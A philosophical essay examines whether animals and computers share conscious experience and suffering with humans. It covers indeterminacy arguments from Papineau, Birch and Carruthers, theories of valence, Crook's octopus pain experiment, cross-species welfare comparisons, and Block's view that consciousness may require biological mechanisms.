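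In *Theories of Consciousness*, Papineau treats consciousness-as-such as a determinable whose determinates are specific conscious properties, such as being in pain, tasting chocolate and seeing an elephant. He also counts being a Ford as a determinate of being a car, so he uses these terms more loosely than Johnson or Funkhouser. Papineau is a physicalist about the determinates and has no doubt that they exist, but he doubts that the general concept of consciousness picks out any one kind of state.

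His argument begins with how scientists test theories of consciousness. They check whether the states a theory counts as conscious are the ones people are aware of having. Suppose a theory passes this test perfectly, and people are aware of all and only those states that involve oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the sensory cortex. Suppose these states also share a way of representing the world. To apply the result to a lobster, we would have to know whether to look for the oscillations or the kind of representation.

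Chemists already knew that water is wet and colourless and fills lakes, so they could look for whatever explains those features. Physicists likewise knew that heating a thing raises its temperature and that two bodies in contact reach the same temperature. Papineau thinks we have almost no comparable idea of what consciousness-as-such does. We can list pains, itches, moods and sights and then think "one of those", but we cannot work out from such a list which new cases belong on it.

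Papineau denies that when we call a state "conscious" we mean that its owner can think about it. That definition would give the word a definite meaning, but it would also imply that a one-year-old who cannot yet think about her own mind feels nothing when she falls over. Our concept allows for experiences that nobody reflects on, but it does not determine which of the states nobody reflects on are conscious.

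Papineau argues that any state would strike us as being like something if we could recognise it in ourselves and recreate it in imagination, as we can with pain but not with high blood pressure. He is answering the objection that there is an obvious difference between states that feel like something and states that do not. He compares the objector to someone who believes that certain events appear on television because they give off a special glow that cameras detect, when in fact any event can appear if a camera is pointing at it.

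The comparison does more to explain why we would believe in a special property than to show that there isn't one. A phenomenal realist can reply that a toothache hurts before the person who has it pays attention to it. Papineau can agree, since he thinks the pain is a real physical state whether or not anyone reflects on it. But he denies that pains, sights, moods and itches share some further property that would also sort the states of lobsters into conscious and unconscious.

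### Birch's argument

Birch works out what follows for ethics. His target is a posteriori materialism, also called type-B materialism. On this view, conscious states are physical states, but nobody could discover this by analysing the concept of consciousness, just as nobody could discover that water is H₂O by analysing the concept of water. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, describes it as the view of most contemporary materialists. Birch argues that it leaves the reference of "conscious" indeterminate:

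1. Beliefs often help to determine what a concept refers to. My belief that platypuses are mammals that lay eggs helps to make my concept a concept of platypuses.
2. According to a posteriori materialists, many of our beliefs about consciousness are false, including the beliefs that it is irreducible and that its whole nature is open to us from the inside. These beliefs cannot explain how the concept refers to a physical property.
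3. Experts cannot fix the reference for us. A patient with mistaken ideas about arthritis still refers to arthritis, because she defers to doctors, but textbooks on consciousness send readers back to their own experience.
4. The remaining option is that the concept refers to whatever property it tracks, meaning the property that all and only the states we would call conscious in our own case have.
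5. In people, the concept tracks both F and N, because the two always occur together.
6. So nothing makes the concept refer to F and not N, or to N and not F.

Other theories of mind avoid this problem. A dualist accepts the beliefs that step 2 discards and can say that "conscious" refers to the special property that fits them. A follower of Lewis could say that the word has two meanings, one for having a state that plays the right causal role and one for the state that plays it in us, and that speakers need only make clear which they mean.

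The moral part of the argument depends on what Birch calls the higher priority principle. Under this principle, if a being's interests register in its conscious experience, for instance as good or bad feelings, they deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. The principle does not specify how much higher. It also allows that conscious beings without pleasant or unpleasant feelings could matter, such as a rational creature that consciously notices whether its plans succeed.

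Many animals already seem to meet every condition for the higher priority except the disputed one, that their states are conscious. Birch gives the example of a 2021 study in which Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. A local anaesthetic stopped them from grooming the wound. They came to avoid the chamber where they had been injured and to prefer one where they had received the anaesthetic. There is similar evidence that fish, birds and crabs treat injury as bad and change their behaviour in response. If only consciousness is in doubt, and "conscious" is indeterminate between F and N, then it is indeterminate whether these animals' interests deserve the higher priority.

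### Ordinary vagueness is a smaller problem

Most biological words have borderline cases. The layered cortex of mammals evolved gradually, so some ancestral animals probably had a cortex that was neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. If N requires layers, those animals were borderline cases of N. Birch calls this mild indeterminacy, because every living mammal clearly has a neocortex and few species, if any, fall near the boundary.

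A crow, by contrast, is not a borderline case of either F or N if it has F and lacks N. The table is based on the assumptions that crows have F and that N requires a layered cortex.

| Creature | If "conscious" names N | If "conscious" names F |
|---|---|---|
| Human adult | Conscious | Conscious |
| Ancestor with a partly layered cortex and F | Borderline | Conscious |
| Crow | Not conscious | Conscious |
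| Oak tree | Not conscious | Not conscious |

More research on crow brains would confirm both entries in the crow's row, but it would not settle which one determines whether "conscious" applies to crows. The same is true for every bird, reptile, fish, octopus and insect that has F, which is why Birch calls this indeterminacy radical.

He considers several rules for deciding how to treat such animals. One lets us treat them either as conscious or as not conscious, if we are consistent. But then our treatment of most of the animal kingdom depends on an arbitrary first choice. Another requires us to treat them as conscious whenever they might suffer. But this rule gives a definite duty no more weight than an indefinite one, even when we can save only one of two animals from torture and only one is definitely conscious. Giving definitely conscious animals priority, or extra weight, would avoid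 that result, but it would also favour mammals just because their neurons are like ours.

To show what is wrong with this favouritism, Birch imagines a bird species that evolves human-level ethical thought. The birds form their concept of consciousness by reflecting on their own states, and it is indeterminate whether the concept refers to F or to the neural property that realizes F in birds. The rule that favours definite cases would allow them to put other birds' interests ahead of ours, and the permissive rule would allow them to treat human beings as if we felt nothing.

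The example also suggests how the indeterminacy could end. Suppose the birds learned English and used "conscious" for their own states as we do for ours, and the two species came to treat it as one word. The states its users applied it to by introspection would all have F, but only the human ones would have N, so by the tracking test in step 4 the shared word would refer to F. Someone who thinks "conscious" names N could object that the birds had merely changed its meaning. If so, what the word refers to depends partly on who uses it, and it would be strange for a fish's moral standing to depend on that.

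Birch says these consequences are a reason to hope that some other theory is true, but he does not treat them as evidence against materialism, since a theory can be unwelcome and still true.

### Carruthers on graded similarity

Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he first claims that phenomenal consciousness is all-or-nothing. Even being barely awake after an anaesthetic, or seeing an indistinct shape in the mist, is definitely like something. Carruthers identifies consciousness with the global broadcasting of a certain kind of perceptual content. In people, broadcasting is also all-or-nothing, because brain activity either crosses a threshold and spreads widely or fails to spread.

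In people, broadcast information reaches systems for speech, reflective thought and thinking about one's own mind. A monkey, a salmon and a honeybee may each have some systems that resemble some of ours, but these resemblances do not place the species in a single order. One animal may be more like us than another in planning but less like us in memory. An all-or-nothing concept of consciousness needs a cut-off among these cases, and Carruthers argues that the way we apply the concept to ourselves does not supply one. He concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are phenomenally conscious, and says the same of human infants and some adults with brain damage.

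The crow experiment does not counter this argument, even if the delay neurons turn out to have a sharp threshold like ours. Carruthers could accept that broadcasting in crows is all-or-nothing, because the argument depends on how closely the systems that receive the broadcast resemble human ones, which is a matter of degree.

Birch describes an analogy from Carruthers's 2019 book in which someone often remarks that a place is "that sort of neighbourhood", and the places she has in mind have both little poverty and few guns. In another country, a place might have one feature without the other. We could take her there and see which places she called "that sort". To do the same with consciousness, we would have to give her a salmon's mental state and ask her to classify it from the inside. Carruthers thinks there is no truth about what she would say.

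His first premise is open to doubt, because all his cases are human. If broadcasting in people is all-or-nothing, that would explain why people never notice a borderline experience, but such experience could still be possible in a creature whose brain works differently. Birch thinks materialists should accept that consciousness can have borderline cases. If they do, Carruthers's salmon might be somewhat conscious, or neither clearly conscious nor clearly not. But this would not help with the choice between F and N, which does not depend on whether either property has sharp boundaries.

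Carruthers adds that the missing fact "doesn't matter in the slightest", because once we know how a salmon's mind works and how it resembles ours, there is nothing more to know. Eric Thomson, a commenter on the piece, objected that cats might really have experiences even if our concepts give us no way to learn about them. Carruthers replied that this objection assumes experience is something beyond what science can describe.

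### Asking whether it feels the same

Block accepts the assumption that Carruthers rejects, or something close to it. He had already considered the suggestion that we could simply decide how to extend "conscious" to creatures with a different physical make-up, such as Commander Data. According to *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin, 2015), Block replied that if consciousness is real and has a scientific nature, we cannot decide its extent, and such stipulations "need not stick". However we define the word, we can still ask whether the other creature's state feels the same as ours.

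The reply works against anyone who thinks that redefining a word could settle what a crow feels. Suppose a committee of scientists votes to use "conscious" for F. The next day, someone looks at a grey square and wonders whether the crow has anything like *this*. The vote did not answer that question, which does not use the word "conscious".

It is less effective against Papineau and Birch, who are not proposing a definition. They can say that "feels the same" is indeterminate in the same way as "conscious". In people, two experiences that feel the same are alike in both function and neurons. The crow's state may be like ours in function but not in neurons, and our practice of comparing feelings may not determine which likeness counts. We can then ask whether the crow's state feels the same as ours without there being an answer. But Block can reply that their argument assumes that the feeling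 is one of these physical properties and that we know it merely by tracking it. Someone who is sure that there is an answer about the crow could take the argument as a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Looking for a natural kind

Other philosophers accept that our present concept is thin and expect science to give it more content. Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, compare consciousness with hepatitis. Doctors used to diagnose hepatitis from signs such as jaundice and fever. They noticed that one form spread in outbreaks and another took longer to appear. Researchers then found the viruses responsible, and tests for these viruses can now correct a diagnosis based on symptoms.

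Researchers could start with the marks of consciousness, such as verbal report, voluntary control and later memory, then add new marks and see which ones come and go together. If a single property explains why a group of marks clusters, that property is a natural kind, and consciousness may be that kind. The property might be a way of processing information that many sorts of brain could share, or it might depend on the chemistry and structure of particular neurons.

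Carruthers argued that "conscious" is not a natural-kind term because we use it to refer to felt qualities, not to whatever underlies them. Bayne and Shea reply that we can intend to refer to both if the felt quality is itself a natural kind. They add that a concept can refer to a natural kind even if its users never meant it to.

We still have to choose between F and N. Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, suggests that a concept refers to the property that explains why our inferences with it succeed. For example, if someone consciously sees a square, we can infer that she will probably remember it. Birch objects that F and N explain this equally well. At one level, broadcast information reaches the memory system, and at another, certain neurons activate others in the hippocampus. To separate the two explanations, we would need successful inferences about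 creatures with F but not N. But counting inferences about conscious crows as successful already assumes that "conscious" refers to F.

Shea could use Yablo's idea of proportional causes to get out of the circle. If the woman would still have remembered the square had different cells done the broadcasting, then N includes more detail than the explanation needs, and F explains her memory better. This judgment is about a person, so it assumes nothing about crows. But it favours F only as an explanation of what consciousness *does*. Anyone who thinks the particular cells might affect how the square looks, even if they don't affect memory, will not accept that explaining memory settles what a word for feelings refers to.

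Bayne and Shea make a similar case for looking past human peculiarities. People ordinarily encounter nitrogen only as a gas, but once chemists understood it, they could see that it would be a liquid if cold enough. Similarly, if a way of processing information explains why the marks of consciousness cluster, we could see that a certain type of neuron is only the mammalian way of carrying it out. They admit that the research might instead yield a good test for consciousness in mammals but leave us with little idea whether crustaceans are conscious.

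Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, warns that the strategy could go wrong at the start, when researchers classify cases as conscious or unconscious. In one experiment, a word such as "hospital" flashes between two other words, and the subject must then complete "hos–" with any word *except* the one that flashed. Researchers usually assume that people who answer "hospital" did not consciously see it. But people do better when paid for correct answers, which suggests that they may have seen the word and not trusted what they saw. If researchers misclassify these people, and consciousness involves more than one natural kind, they may dismiss one of the kinds as unconscious and never find the mistake. The same doubt applies to the crows, which may have faintly seen some of the squares they reported as absent.

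There may also be more than one underlying kind of consciousness. Hepatitis, for example, turned out to be caused by several different viruses. If consciousness is similar, people and crows could both be called conscious and show the same signs of it without sharing the same underlying kind.

### Choosing a meaning

Chin thinks that scientists who find several overlapping kinds may choose between them. Biologists do this with "species". Some count animals as one species if they can interbreed, while others go by shared ancestry, and the two methods sometimes classify the same animals differently. Chin argues that each group can legitimately use the meaning that suits its research, within the limits of the evidence. Similarly, one laboratory could use "conscious" for a neural kind and another for a functional kind.

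The obvious objection is that we cannot define a mouse's experience "into or out of existence", as David Chalmers wrote. Carruthers agrees that we could stipulate a boundary, but adds that this would not be a discovery. Chin replies that the proposal is compatible with what we learn from introspection about our own experience, and that choosing between real kinds is not arbitrary in the way that setting a minimum number of grains for a heap would be.

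This is sensible for research, and it would stop two laboratories from arguing when they agree about every fact. It is less useful for deciding how to treat animals. If a fish farmer asks whether fish feel the hook, he will not be satisfied to learn that they do in one laboratory's sense but not in another's. Both laboratories could agree that the fish has F and lacks N, and the farmer would still have to decide which of these matters morally.

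### Particular experiences without a general one

All these arguments concern the most general level at which creatures might share phenomenal character. Shea points out, crediting a 2010 paper he wrote with Bayne, that one can accept the determinates of consciousness and doubt the determinable. One can believe in pain, the taste of chocolate and the look of a red cube without assuming that they all share a further property.

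Such experiences would then not be determinates of consciousness, since nothing can be a determinate of a property that does not exist. Their kinds would be separate, as colour and pitch are for Johnson, but pain could still be a determinable. So a person and a crow could share pain even if "conscious" named no property common to all experiences.

Papineau hopes this will help with some of the moral questions. We may be able to show, without a theory of consciousness-as-such, that an animal is in pain, because we know more about what pain does. He guesses that cows definitely feel pain, that it may be indeterminate whether lobsters do, and that it is even less determinate for stranger creatures. The approach is limited to experiences we have concepts for, and a bat's sonar may give it experiences of a kind we cannot name.

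The choice between F and N arises again at this level. Human pain has a functional side and a neural side, and the two have always occurred together in the people who taught us the word. What we know about the role of pain gives some reason to think that "pain" names the functional property, in which case the word would also apply to the crow and perhaps the lobster. But if we ignore that knowledge and use "pain" to mean only *this feeling*, we have no basis for choosing between the two properties, like the child who has seen only scarlet.

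## Suffering in a hen and in a person

Even if "conscious" names nothing common to all experiences, a person and a crow might share pain, and perhaps also something broader than pain. Nausea and grief are unpleasant, though they are not pains in the ordinary sense, and whatever a hen feels when she breaks a bone is presumably unpleasant too. Philosophers and scientists call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience its *valence*. If all unpleasant experiences feel alike in some way, valence is a phenomenal property that very different creatures could share.

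Suffering can feel different even within one person. A burn is a sharp heat in one place, nausea is a heaving unease in the gut, and grief may have no bodily location. Many people look for a feeling common to all three and cannot find one. Philosophers call this the *heterogeneity problem* and have mostly discussed it in relation to pleasures. Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, rejects the idea that everything we enjoy shares a special feeling of "pleasure itself", saying "there simply is no such feeling".

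A person can compare her own bad experiences from memory. If they have no feel in common, it is hard to see why hers would share one with a hen's. But if her burns and griefs share a feel despite their differences, the fact that a hen's experience is very different from hers is not evidence that it lacks that feel.

### Like colour or like loudness

In 2006 the philosopher Roger Crisp proposed that enjoyableness is a determinable. The warmth of sunbathing and the cold sweetness of lemonade are different ways for an experience to be enjoyable, as red and blue are different ways for a thing to be coloured. Heathwood, in a review of Crisp's *Reasons and the Good*, explains that this view is attractive because it lets enjoyable experiences differ as much as they seem to, while still treating enjoyableness as a feature of the experiences themselves. By the same reasoning, a burn, nausea and grief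 could all be determinates of unpleasantness, and we would have no more reason to expect a common ingredient in them than in red and blue.

Shelly Kagan suggested a different comparison in 1992, which Crisp discusses in a workshop draft, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003). The tinkle of a bell and the honk of a horn contain no third sound in common, but we can still rank them by volume. Kagan thought pleasantness might likewise be a dimension along which experiences vary. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* develops this into "dimensionalism", the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single hedonic dimension.

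If unpleasantness is like loudness, it varies only in degree. A hen's pain and a person's could then be exactly as unpleasant as each other while differing in every other way, just as a drum and a trumpet can be equally loud. If unpleasantness is like colour, the burning quality of a burn is itself a specific way of being unpleasant. A hen whose pain had some other quality would then suffer in a different way from us, although both ways would be forms of unpleasantness.

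Heathwood objects that Crisp's account leaves out what we most want explained, such as why sweet tastes are enjoyable and bitter ones are not. That question seems reasonable, whereas "Why is red a colour?" may have no answer. The objection is more serious for other species. A person can tell that her own nausea is unpleasant by having it, but to classify a hen's unfamiliar sensation, we would need to know what makes a sensation unpleasant.

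Another of Heathwood's examples is a professional wine taster who no longer enjoys the wine by the hundredth sip but still classifies it correctly. If the wine's pleasantness was part of its taste, the taste should have changed, and she should have trouble recognising it. This counts against the comparison with colour more than the one with loudness, because a tune remains recognisable when someone turns the volume down, and a flavour might likewise remain recognisable when it becomes less pleasant.

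Crisp raised his own objection to Kagan in the 2003 draft. People can sort sounds by volume because they hear how loud each one is. If unpleasantness were like volume, they should be able to find it by attending to each bad experience, and the heterogeneity problem is that they can't. A defender of Kagan could reply that people do rank bad experiences, for instance when they say that a burn was worse than a night of food poisoning. But they may only be reporting which one they would rather avoid, which would fit a quite different theory.

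### Wanting it to stop, or representing it as bad

According to *attitudinal* theories, unpleasant experiences have one thing in common, which is that the subject wants them to stop. Crisp defended a theory of this kind in the draft, before he adopted the comparison with colour. He added that the attitude must be a response to how the experience feels. Otherwise the theory would misclassify the experience of someone who welcomes a first serious pain out of curiosity, or of an artist who finds creative work acutely stressful but wants the experience because she thinks it is valuable.

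Heathwood supports this approach with the example of fingernails on a blackboard, a sound that many people cannot bear and others do not mind. If unpleasantness belonged to the sound sensation itself, one group would be wrong about its own experience. A perfume can also become sickening after an hour although it smells the same. These cases are persuasive if the sensation is the same in both groups or at both times, but a defender of felt unpleasantness will question whether it is.

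On an attitudinal theory, a hen and a person who both suffer share an attitude towards their experiences. Whether they also share a feeling depends on whether the attitude has a feel of its own. If wanting an experience to stop always feels a certain way, the theory again implies a common feeling, and we can ask again why nobody finds it in both burns and grief. If the attitude need not feel like anything, two people could have experiences that felt exactly the same, though one was agony and the other bliss. Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, argues that this sort of theory reverses the order of explanation. Most of us would say that we want nausea to stop because it is unpleasant, not the other way round.

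Animals raise a further difficulty, because the attitude has to be about an experience. A hen that jumps off a hot surface wants to get away from it, but it is less obvious that she has any attitude toward her own sensations.

Representational theories avoid this difficulty. On these theories, unpleasant experiences share the feature of representing something as bad. The pain of a burned hand represents the damage as bad, and grief represents a death as bad. Birch describes a 2018 version by Carruthers, on which valence is a non-conceptual representation of value. A hen could have such a representation without having the concept of badness.

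Two creatures that represent things in the same way share a phenomenal kind only if that way of representing affects how experiences feel, and only when the states that have it are conscious. Birch cites experiments in which larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones, even though the sums appeared too briefly for anyone to see them consciously. The results suggest, but do not prove, that the brain can represent value unconsciously. If it can, two creatures could share valence in Carruthers's sense while one of them felt nothing.

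### Crook's octopuses

Robyn Crook's 2021 octopus experiment, one of Birch's examples, shows how much we can learn about valence from behaviour. Crook took a test developed to detect the emotional side of pain in mammals and used it on 29 pygmy octopuses, with bodies about 14 millimetres long. The tank had a plain grey chamber in the middle, a spotted chamber at one end and a striped one at the other. On the first day each octopus explored for 15 minutes while Crook recorded which end it preferred. The next day it spent 20 minutes shut in each end chamber, each time after an injection in one arm. Five or six hours later it could again go where it liked.

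The first part of the experiment used 15 octopuses. Eight received dilute acetic acid before their time in the chamber they had preferred, and the other seven received harmless salt water instead. All 15 received salt water before their time in the other chamber. The eight given acid later avoided the chamber they had preferred, while the other seven showed no change.

Crook injected the other octopuses with acid or salt water before putting them in the preferred chamber. She then injected all of them with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, at the same spot before putting them in the less preferred one. The octopuses given acid came to prefer the chamber where the lidocaine took effect, but those given salt water did not, so lidocaine was apparently not attractive in itself. Crook also recorded nerve signals travelling from dissected arms towards the brain. Acid set off more than 30 minutes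 of activity, which lidocaine quickly silenced.

In *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, Schnell and colleagues point out that the experiment lacked a control group of octopuses that received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. All the octopuses that received acid and then lidocaine had been shut in their favourite chamber with acid in an arm. The first part of the experiment showed that this alone makes octopuses avoid a chamber, so they might have moved to the other end just to get away from it. Schnell and colleagues therefore have only medium confidence that octopuses value pain relief, although they find the avoidance of the acid chamber convincing.

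They also observe that lidocaine acts at the wound, not in the brain. An octopus that seeks it out wants at least to end the processing of signals from the injury. A preference for a drug that acted on brain areas involved in pain would be better evidence that the animal wanted to end a feeling. This distinction matters for attitudinal theories, which require the animal's attitude to be about its experience.

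Scientific American's *Octopus 'Teachers' Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* described the study as the strongest evidence yet that octopuses "feel pain like mammals do". The description is reasonable if "like" means that the state plays a similar part in the animal's life. The octopuses remembered where something bad had happened and changed their choices long after the injection, in a place that had not caused the injury. We would expect this if their brains represented the injury as bad, so on Carruthers's account it is good evidence that octopuses and people share valence.

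For an octopus to share a feeling with us, its representation of badness must also be conscious, and the experience must have some felt quality in common with ours. Birch argues that if a posteriori materialism were true, it would be indeterminate whether the representation is conscious. The experiment would have had the same result if the octopus's unpleasant experiences felt unlike anything in human suffering, as long as they led it to avoid the chamber.

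A partial reply comes from evolution. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, considers animals with "inverted valence", which would show every sign of enjoying what they hated. Browning thinks we can set this possibility aside because an animal that approached what it hated and fled from what it loved would be unlikely to survive. If an octopus feels anything about the acid, it probably feels bad. This argument doesn't settle whether "feels bad" describes a quality that both species experience or only whatever feeling makes each avoid things, which is the question that divides Crisp and Kagan from their rivals.

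### Separate scales

Even if a hen and a person share a felt dimension of unpleasantness, we may still be unable to say whose suffering is worse. Scientists can estimate where each animal stands between its own worst and its own best, but they have no formula for converting one animal's scale into another's. People who make decisions about animals often need such comparisons. Browning, for example, imagines a zoo manager who can buy either logs for ten lungfish or a heated rock for one lion, and wants to improve the animals' lives as much as possible.

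The problem arises even within a species. Browning imagines giving crayfish to two otters, Paddy and Sneezy. Paddy's calls and changes in heart rate add up to a score of 200, and Sneezy's to 100. These scores could mean either that Paddy enjoys the crayfish more or that Sneezy enjoys them just as much but shows it less.

Browning distinguishes comparing the intensity of two experiences from comparing their qualitative character. The distinction is sound, since a hen's pain could be as intense as a person's and otherwise feel quite different. But we can compare their intensities only if the two pains share some dimension. If Johnson was right that qualities are comparable only under a shared determinable, asking which of two wholly unrelated feelings is worse would be like asking whether navy is more intense than middle C.

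However, a shared determinable, unpleasantness, is not enough to compare a hen's suffering with a person's. Scarlet and navy are both colours, but neither is more of a colour than the other. If unpleasantness is like colour, we cannot rank two experiences from bad to worse just by knowing that both are unpleasant. If it is like loudness, we can rank them, and there may be a zero point where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. But each creature's scale ends at its own worst experience, and we still lack a common unit for those scales.

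Two thermometers show why. Suppose each has marks from 0, at the freezing point of water, to 10, at the highest temperature its tube can register. One reads 6 and the other reads 3. Both measure the same determinable, temperature, but we can't say which reading is hotter until we know how hot 10 is on each thermometer. We could find out by putting both in the same warm water, but we can't give a hen and a person the same pain and compare where it falls on their scales.

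### A hen's 6 and a person's 3

Suppose a hen's pain is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain a hen can feel, and a person's pain is 3 on a similar scale, where 10 is the worst pain a person can feel. Suppose also that equal steps on each scale are equal steps in intensity, so that for the same creature, a 6 is twice as intense as a 3.

Let *k* be the intensity of the hen's worst pain divided by the intensity of the person's worst pain. On the human scale, the hen's pain is then 6 × *k* and the person's is 3, so the hen's pain is more intense whenever *k* is greater than one half. The table shows the result for five values of *k*.

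| Assumption about the hen's worst pain | *k* | Hen's pain on the human scale | Person's pain | More intense pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One and a half times as intense as the person's worst | 1.5 | 9 | 3 | The hen's, by three times |
| As intense as the person's worst | 1 | 6 | 3 | The hen's, by two times |
| Half as intense | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| A quarter as intense | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3 | The person's, by two times |
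| Weaker in proportion to the number of neurons | about 0.0025 | about 0.015 | 3 | The person's, by about 200 times |

The measurements are the same in every row, so the verdict depends on the assumption. Using a scale from 0 to 10 for both creatures may suggest the second row, but it does not justify it. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, make this point about a scale on which each subject's worst state is −1 and its best is 1. The choice of numbers for the worst and best states that any subject can have is arbitrary, but assuming that every subject can reach those states is a substantive claim, because some subjects may be capable of more intense experiences than others.

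In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, which Faria (2024) reviews, the philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that there is no such difference in overall welfare and concludes that animals of all species have an equal capacity for it. This would support the second row if welfare depended only on how experiences feel. If it also depends on other things, such as whether an animal gets what it wants or lives a full life for its kind, two species could have the same capacity for welfare and still differ in how intense their worst pains are.

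We could also try to link the scales by the smallest difference in pain each creature can notice, but this assumes that the difference is the same size for both. Suppose the hen can distinguish 20 levels between no pain and her worst, and the person can distinguish 100. The hen's 6 is then 12 noticeable steps above zero, and the person's 3 is 30 steps above zero, so if the steps are equal, the person's pain is more intense. But a creature that notices finer differences may divide the same range into smaller steps, as a ruler can be marked in millimetres instead of centimetres.

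We cannot learn *k* from the hen's choices either. *The Explanandum* describes tests of whether an animal weighs different needs in a "common currency", for instance whether it will accept something unpleasant to get something it wants. Such tests can show that one discomfort is worse than another for that animal. But if everything a hen feels, pleasant and unpleasant, were twice as intense, she would make exactly the same choices. These tests therefore have the same limitation as Stalnaker's utility scales.

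Attitudinal theories face the same problem. In the 2003 draft, Crisp suggests a unit of well-being that he thought would allow comparisons between people: one minute of an experience that the subject prefers, with a certain strength, to nothing. To extend it to hens, we would need to know whether a hen's strongest desire is as strong as a person's. A representational theory would have to explain how a hen's way of representing something as very bad compares with ours.

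If doubling the intensity of all of a hen's feelings would not change her behavior, a defender of the Frege–Schlick view will say that *k* has no true value. A phenomenal realist will answer that the doubled pain would hurt more, whether or not anyone could tell. A physicalist who agrees with the realist still needs the shared physical quantity, which neuroscientists have not yet found.

### Estimating the range

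*Weighing Animal Welfare*, which Bob Fischer edited for Oxford University Press in 2024, is the most sustained attempt to replace such guesses with estimates. It grew out of a project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities that ran from May 2021 to February 2023. Fischer explains in *New Open Access Book* that the team estimated differences in animals' capacity for welfare so that people could compare the benefits of helping different species. He acknowledges that there is no accepted method for such comparisons and treats the results as tentative.

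Since no one can observe intensity directly, the team looked for proxies, observable traits that might vary with it, though inferences from them are uncertain. Rethink Priorities' earlier report *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* concludes that humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar ranges of intensity, and that no species is likely to have only extremely mild experiences. Animals with more complex emotional lives generally seem to have wider ranges, but some aspects of intelligence seem to go with a wider range and others with a narrower one.

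Intelligence could increase or reduce suffering. A person can dread what an injury will mean for her next ten years, which makes it worse. She can also understand that a dentist's drill will soon stop. An animal that cannot reason about its injuries might need a stronger signal to make it protect itself, which would be a reason to take even the first row of the table seriously.

The simplest proxy is the number of neurons. A hen has roughly 200 million and a person about 86 billion. The last row of the table follows if intensity is proportional to neuron count. But a person's extra neurons might be used for language or for telling faces apart, without making a burn hurt more. Fischer and Sebo consider neuron counts clearly unreliable for many purposes, but add that more complex proxies bring disagreements that are hard to resolve.

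Nobody can check a proxy for suffering directly against the suffering itself. Doctors can test a behavioural sign of pain in people by asking them how much it hurts, although people vary in how they report pain. To test whether a trait predicts intensity in both hens and people, researchers would need an independent way to compare how intensely each suffers, which would make the proxy unnecessary. Browning concludes that comparisons have to rely on assumptions of similarity, which are better justified in some cases than in others. More recently, Schnell and colleagues declined to rank octopuses, squid and nautiluses by "levels" of sentience, partly because the evidence has too many gaps.

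Some comparisons are still safe. Fischer and Sebo describe a dog that appears to be in agony from a severed artery and a man with a papercut. Suppose the dog's pain is 9 on its own scale and the man's is 0.5 on his. The dog's pain is more intense unless its worst pain is less than one eighteenth as intense as a human being's, which would be surprising if mammals have similar ranges. The hen's 6 is more intense than the person's 3 only if the top of the hen's scale is more than half as intense as the top of the person's, and nobody yet has good evidence about whether it is.

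## What computers could share with us

A hen has a brain and can be injured, so much of the doubt about her suffering concerns how bad it is. With computers, the first doubt is whether they feel anything. Commander Data, the android in Block's Harder Problem, has a counterpart for every human mental state that common sense recognises, but actual computers do not. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can write that it is thirsty, but no state in it does what thirst does in an animal, because it has no body that needs water. Actual computers therefore differ from us in the roles their states play as well as in what physically realizes those states.

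People who think that computers could be conscious often accept *computational functionalism*, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. If this view is right, a computer could share phenomenality with an octopus, and it could also share pain if it ran the computations that constitute pain. In a report for Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd writes that current AI systems do not appear to run the relevant computations, but that leading functionalists see no obvious technical barrier to building systems that do.

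### Beneath the computation

In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025), Block argues that functionalists have been too hasty, because consciousness may require particular mechanisms and not just the computations they carry out. A computational role, such as adding, is a pattern of inputs, outputs and steps in between, which gears, relays or transistors can all realize. Block calls the mechanisms that realize a role "subcomputational" because they lie below the level at which we describe the computation. "Meat" is a joking name for our own mechanisms, from a short story in which intelligent machines are appalled to learn that humans think with meat.

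Only some processes can be reproduced by a different mechanism. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but a machine could simulate every step of freezing without anything in it turning to ice. In a 2026 conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said that we do not know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing. Carroll objected that a person inside a simulated storm would say they were getting wet. But saying so is not the same as feeling wet, and the dispute is over whether a simulated person could feel anything.

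Block's candidate mechanism is the mixture of electrical and chemical signalling in nervous systems. Signals travel electrically within a neuron and usually cross to the next one chemically. He finds a hint of this mixture's importance in comb jellies, sea animals that may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree. At one stage of their lives, their nervous system is almost wholly electrical. Block describes them as an evolutionary dead end, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems gave rise to insects, octopuses and people.

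This is weak evidence, and Block presents the idea as speculation. Biologists still disagree about which branch is oldest, and comb jellies have survived very well. Even if chemical signalling made complex animals possible, it may have done so by improving learning. That would show that it matters for what brains can compute, but not that it matters for feeling.

Neurons use ions such as potassium and calcium, but Block told Carroll that a different substance might support a similar mechanism. An artificial device with such a mechanism could share phenomenality with an animal, but if the hypothesis is true, an ordinary computer could not, no matter how many computational roles it shared with the animal.

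Whether we compare computations or mechanisms can change which candidate is more like us. A language model may be more like us than an ant is in what it computes, but the ant's mechanisms are far closer to ours. Block gives each way of extrapolating from the human case a probability of 50 per cent. This is more consistent with his claim that the question about Data is open than with the view that our biology is probably essential.

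The claim that mechanisms matter can also be read in two ways. Mechanisms might determine whether a system feels anything, as Block suggests, or only which qualities it feels, as on Shoemaker's two-level view. On the second reading, a computer with the right functional role would have experiences, but alien ones. Evidence that brain chemistry affects experience is consistent with both readings. Psychedelic drugs, for example, change how things look by acting on chemical receptors, but this does not show that a system without such receptors would feel nothing.

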